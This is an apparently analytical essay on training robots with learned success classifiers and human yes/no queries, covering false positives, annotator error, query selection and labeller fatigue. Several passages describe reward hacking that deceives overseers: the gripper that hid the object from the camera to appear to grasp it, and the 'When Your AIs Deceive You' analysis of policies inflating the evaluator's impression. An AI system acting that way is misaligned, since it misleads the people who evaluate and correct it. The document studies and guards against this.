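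Experiments on real robots confirm that false positives are the main danger. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an arm to put a lid on a pot. With an unadapted vision-language model as the success classifier, false positives were frequent and the policy was much weaker. Adjusting the model's prompt to fit demonstrations of the task raised the success rate by 20% after about 100 attempts, and the policy then matched one trained on the correct reward. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that the best of its reward models, which were trained on a large collection of robot recordings, narrowed but did not close the gap to human-provided rewards on a real robot.

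Some errors are systematic, so collecting more verdicts from the same model will not average them out. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small models compared pairs of images from four simulated manipulation tasks, with every pair shown in both orders. A consistent judge would have chosen the second image half the time, but these models picked it in at least 80% of their choices. A program can catch this error without a person by asking the model to compare each pair in both orders and discarding any pair on which the verdicts conflict.

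People are still needed to catch errors that such checks cannot reveal. *Preference VLM* (2025) gets comparisons from a vision-language model, filters out the doubtful ones, and uses a limited number of human answers to adapt the model. Filtering alone left the feedback unreliable. With the human answers, the method matched or exceeded earlier ones while using up to 50% fewer human annotations, and the adapted model reduced the need for new human feedback on similar tasks by 75%. Each human answer improves both the vision-language model and the robot's reward, so the number of answers needed per task falls as the robot learns more tasks of the same kind.

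## When does a person's answer fail to correct the classifier?

These label counts are of little use if the person answers wrongly, or if the robot never asks about the states its classifier gets wrong. Neither is a serious problem for a mug on an open table. In other tasks, the person can make the same mistake as the classifier, and asking can then make the reward worse.

### Images that mislead the person too

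OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that people trained by comparing clips of its behaviour. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. If this happened in RAQ, the person would answer yes, and the false positive would enter the labelled set as a success.

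The highest-score rule makes such questions common even when misleading views are rare. Suppose that 1 state in 100 gives a misleading view scored 0.97, that nothing else scores above 0.90, and that misleading views occur independently. Twenty-five random questions would most likely include none of them. But the chance that an interval of 250 states contains at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so the highest-score rule would spend about 23 of its 25 questions on them. On a real robot, these views would come in runs, so fewer intervals would contain one at first, but the policy would soon learn to produce more. A person who judges 99% of ordinary images correctly could be wrong about nearly every image the robot shows.

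More answers would not help. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares behaviours by their expected return under that belief. If what the person sees depends only on the state, then unlimited comparisons teach the learner this quantity (up to a constant):

learned return = expected true return, given what the person saw

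If the policy that scores best by this measure is not truly the best, it must make the person overestimate the result more than the truly best policy does, as the gripper did, or perform worse in order to make a good impression, or both. For example, a robot might waste time turning a mug towards the camera. The proof covers comparisons, but a success classifier has the same weakness because it learns to predict what the person will say.

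In the model, the problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. No real person meets that condition, but someone who has just watched the gripper slide in front of the object is less likely to be misled by the final image. A short clip would show that movement, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states.

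OpenAI solved the gripper problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. On a physical robot, a second camera can solve the same problem. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave an automatic judge of simulated household tasks three camera views, so that its verdict would not depend on a single view in which the gripper might hide an object.

Extra camera views help only if the judge compares them. In one failed attempt in *FailBench*, the grapes seemed to be in the gripper in one view, but the other two showed them on the table. A vision-language model received all three views and still called the attempt a success. A person would probably notice the conflict if the views appeared side by side.

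Showing the second view only when the robot's vision system is unsure would also be risky. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested two object detectors on scenes where other objects hid the target. Even in the most heavily blocked scenes, with the threshold set to miss few visible targets, one detector returned a detection of the target 85% of the time and the other 95%.

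The classifier also needs the second view. Suppose the person walks over to the table and correctly labels five false grasps as failures, but the labelled set also contains five real grasps that look the same to the robot's camera. The best the classifier can do is score all ten 0.5. Real and false grasps then both earn a reward of −0.69, so the reward doesn't favor real grasps when training the policy.

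Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot passing a cube between its arms and inserting a peg, then trained detectors to find the failures among attempts that a crude automatic check had accepted. A detector that used only joint velocities caught 97% of the false successes with the cube but 65% with the peg. A detector that used the final camera image caught 99% with the cube and 94% with the peg. Adding force measurements made no measurable difference.

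Even the 65% is optimistic, because it depends on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand. A noiseless simulator records these perfectly, but real sensors would not. A simpler test for a suspected false grasp is to have the robot lift its gripper and see whether the object rises with it.

### Success that one image cannot show

In AVID, Smith and colleagues counted the coffee task as done once the gripper was just above the button, because it was hard to see from the images whether the robot had pressed it. A person could then judge success from the images, but the button press was no longer part of what the robot had to learn. This only works when someone can reliably program the part of the task that is hard to see.

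Success can also depend on what happened earlier. Lyu and colleagues describe a robot that had to lower the heat under a kettle. The knob ended in the low range, so the simulator's check passed the attempt, but the robot had turned the heat up. Only a comparison with the starting image shows the mistake. Rahtz and colleagues had a similar problem with the agent that learned from labels instead of curves, because a single frame cannot show that the agent has just eaten an apple. They gave the reward model five frames at a time so that it could detect the apple disappearing.

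RAQ could handle the knob by showing both the person and the classifier the first image of the attempt next to the current one. Because RAQ computes rewards when it draws a batch, it would have to store a link from each state to the first image of its attempt.

Other results become visible only later. If coffee appears ten seconds after the press, the user can define success as coffee in the cup and let the critic propagate the reward's value back to the press. At the pace of the mug experiment, ten seconds is about 11 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Singh and colleagues used, a reward loses about a tenth of its value over that many steps. But the robot has to wait for the coffee, and the attempt must not end before it arrives.

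If a successful press and a near miss produce identical images throughout the attempt, the classifier cannot learn the difference from labels based on those images. Lang and colleagues also examine a learner that knows exactly how limited the person's view is. In some cases, the person's answers are enough for this learner to determine the true return up to a constant, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains no matter how many answers the person gives.

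### Two or three wrong answers in fifty

Suppose a person can see the outcome but still answers wrongly 5% of the time. In a run with 50 questions, as in the cloth task, the expected number of wrong labels is

50 × 0.05 = 2.5

The chance that all 50 answers are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the chance of five or more errors is about 10%.

An error rate of 5% is realistic for short clips. In *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict robot video, two annotators independently judged whether each clip contained a failure. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. If half the clips contained a failure and the annotators erred independently at the same rate, these values would correspond to error rates of about 6% and 10%. Clips shown with a query should therefore be short.

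In VICE-RAQ, the harm depends on the kind of error, because only a "yes" changes the training data. Suppose the mug run starts with 80 goal examples, all showing the mug on the coaster. The buffer holds 6,200 states, of which 600 show the mug on the coaster and 200 show the odd pose. The simple formula for the best classifier then gives these scores:

| Errors | Score of odd pose | Score of mug on coaster |
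|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.91 |
| One wrong "no" about the mug | 0 | 0.91 |
| One wrong "yes" about the odd pose | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Three wrong "yes" answers about the odd pose | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Wrongly answering "yes" adds the odd pose to the goal examples, so the classifier scores it higher than every ordinary failure. A wrong "no" only leaves out one more picture of a finished task, and the classifier already has 80.

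A wrong "yes" does the most damage when the pose is still rare. With only 20 stored visits instead of 200, one such label would give the pose a score of 0.79. As the policy returned to the pose, the buffer would fill with failure examples. The score would fall to about 0.08 by the time the pose made up 1,000 of 7,000 stored states, after the robot had spent around 1,000 steps on the detour.

RAQ is more likely than VICE-RAQ to recover when a person wrongly accepts a pose. The pose keeps its high score, so the robot will probably ask about it again, and a correct "no" then counts against the earlier "yes". VICE-RAQ discards that "no" and keeps the mistaken image as a goal example for the rest of the run.

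A simple way to protect VICE-RAQ from wrong "yes" answers is to add an image only after two "yes" answers. Suppose the first 20 of the 50 questions come before the robot's first success. With single answers, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" among them is 64%. If errors are independent, requiring a second "yes" cuts it to 5%. The share of real successes that the person fails to confirm rises from 5% to about 10%, but missing a success matters much less than adding a failure.

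Asking the person again about the same picture catches an accidental wrong answer, but a picture that misled them once will probably mislead them again, so the second question should show a different camera view.

Some disagreements have no right answer until someone sets a standard for success. In one of *FailBench*'s sources, an operator could call an attempt "suboptimal" instead of a success or a failure, and another source graded attempts from 1 to 5. The benchmark leaves out the suboptimal attempts and those graded 4 because they are too ambiguous. RAQ has no middle option, so two people may label the same attempt differently.

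A measurable rule removes much of this disagreement. In Singh and colleagues' simulated pushing task, the mug had to finish within 3 centimetres of the goal. Lyu and colleagues' judge writes down the conditions for success before it receives the final images, so the outcome can't influence them. The judge agreed with human labels on 96.8% of 6,500 attempts, compared with 82.5% for the same model given only the instruction and the final images. Part of that gain comes from the additional images the judge uses to write the conditions, including a generated picture of the goal.

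### Questions that people can answer

The robot can also avoid errors by asking easier questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) study robots that learn a reward from comparisons between movements. In their example, a robot trying to halve the range of plausible speeds asks whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference few people could notice. They prove that under volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, a choice between two identical movements is an optimal question.

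They instead choose the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

H is entropy, and ω is one possible set of the person's preferences. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. Ensemble disagreement has the same form, with the networks in place of the possible preferences.

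Suppose the robot asks for a yes-or-no label and assigns equal probability to both answers. If the person is right 95% of the time, the answer provides 0.71 bits of information. If the arm blocks the view and the person is right only 60% of the time, the answer provides 0.03 bits, about 1/25 as much.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method each came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks and, in the two simulations, preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated people, an "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

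RAQ could offer a "can't tell" key. If the person pressed it, RAQ would leave the image out of the labelled set and show the state with the next-highest rating instead. In VICE-RAQ, this key would have the same effect on the training data as "no", but the robot could use it to request another view.

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a cost and stop asking when no remaining question is worth its cost. With this rule, the robot would stop showing the person near-identical pictures of a mug on a coaster.

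The approach relies on an accurate model of when people are unsure, and it doesn't protect against misleading views of the scene. If the gripper only appears to be holding an object, a person will find the question easy and still give the wrong answer.

### States the robot never asks about

Even a perfect labeller can't correct the classifier's score for a state the robot never asks about. The highest-score rule skips any real success that scores low, and a real success can score low when the goal examples share an irrelevant detail. Lyu and colleagues report that a judge given only the instruction may require the robot to close a cabinet door that was open when the task began. A success classifier could learn the same requirement if every goal example showed a closed door. If the robot then put the cup in the cabinet and left the door open, it would receive a low reward and never ask whether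 it had succeeded.

Asking about the lowest scores, as Rahtz and colleagues did for half of their second round of clips, may not help either, because a success scored 0.3 would rank above thousands of plain failures. A person asked about the final images of randomly chosen low-scoring attempts would eventually find a success, but slowly. If 2% of those attempts were real successes, about 35 questions would give an even chance of finding one. Reporting any success they happen to see, as the operator does in *EvoHIL*, takes the person less effort.

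New false positives can also appear after the last question. Singh and colleagues spread their questions over the whole run, so the policy never trained for long without one. If the 25 questions in the mug run came twice as often, they would run out halfway through, and RAQ would train against a fixed classifier for the remaining 45 minutes. VICE-RAQ would be safer because its buffer would keep supplying failure examples.

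If the policy stops learning when training ends, it can no longer drift towards states the classifier misjudges. But a robot that keeps learning will still need to ask a person for labels, especially if its surroundings change. *EvoHIL* reports that fixed visual reward models fail when the scene changes.

Before relying on the classifier, the user can check 30 images drawn at random from those it currently accepts as successes. If all 30 show real successes, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 10% of the images it accepts are false positives. The images must be drawn at random because the 30 highest-scoring ones might all show the same easy success.

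### Someone has to be there

No one seems to have measured how labelling accuracy changes when someone has to stay available for a training run of several hours. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' work as extremely monotonous, and a slow interface gave some of them mild motion sickness during one round of feedback. They recommend paying labellers well, letting them take as many breaks as they want, and using several labellers instead of having one work long sessions.

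RAQ's labeller, by contrast, has too little to do. Once the robot succeeds regularly, nearly every correct answer is "yes", and a person may start pressing the key without looking. In VICE-RAQ, this habit produces the more harmful kind of error, a failure labelled as a success. The system can test for the habit by including a few images that the person or a colleague has already labelled as failures. Five such images would expose someone who always says yes, and would have a 67% chance of catching someone who accepts one failure in five.

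A late answer does less harm than a careless one. If the person takes ten minutes to respond during the mug task and the robot keeps working, the robot will take about 690 more steps with the uncorrected classifier. RAQ can still correct the rewards for those steps when the answer arrives, because it doesn't store rewards. If the robot waited for every answer, 25 delays of ten minutes would add more than four hours to a 90-minute run. With AVID, the robot has to wait, because the answer determines which stage it attempts next.

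The person could answer on a phone from another room, which would shorten the delays. But they would see only what the cameras show, and could no longer check a doubtful grasp by looking at the table.
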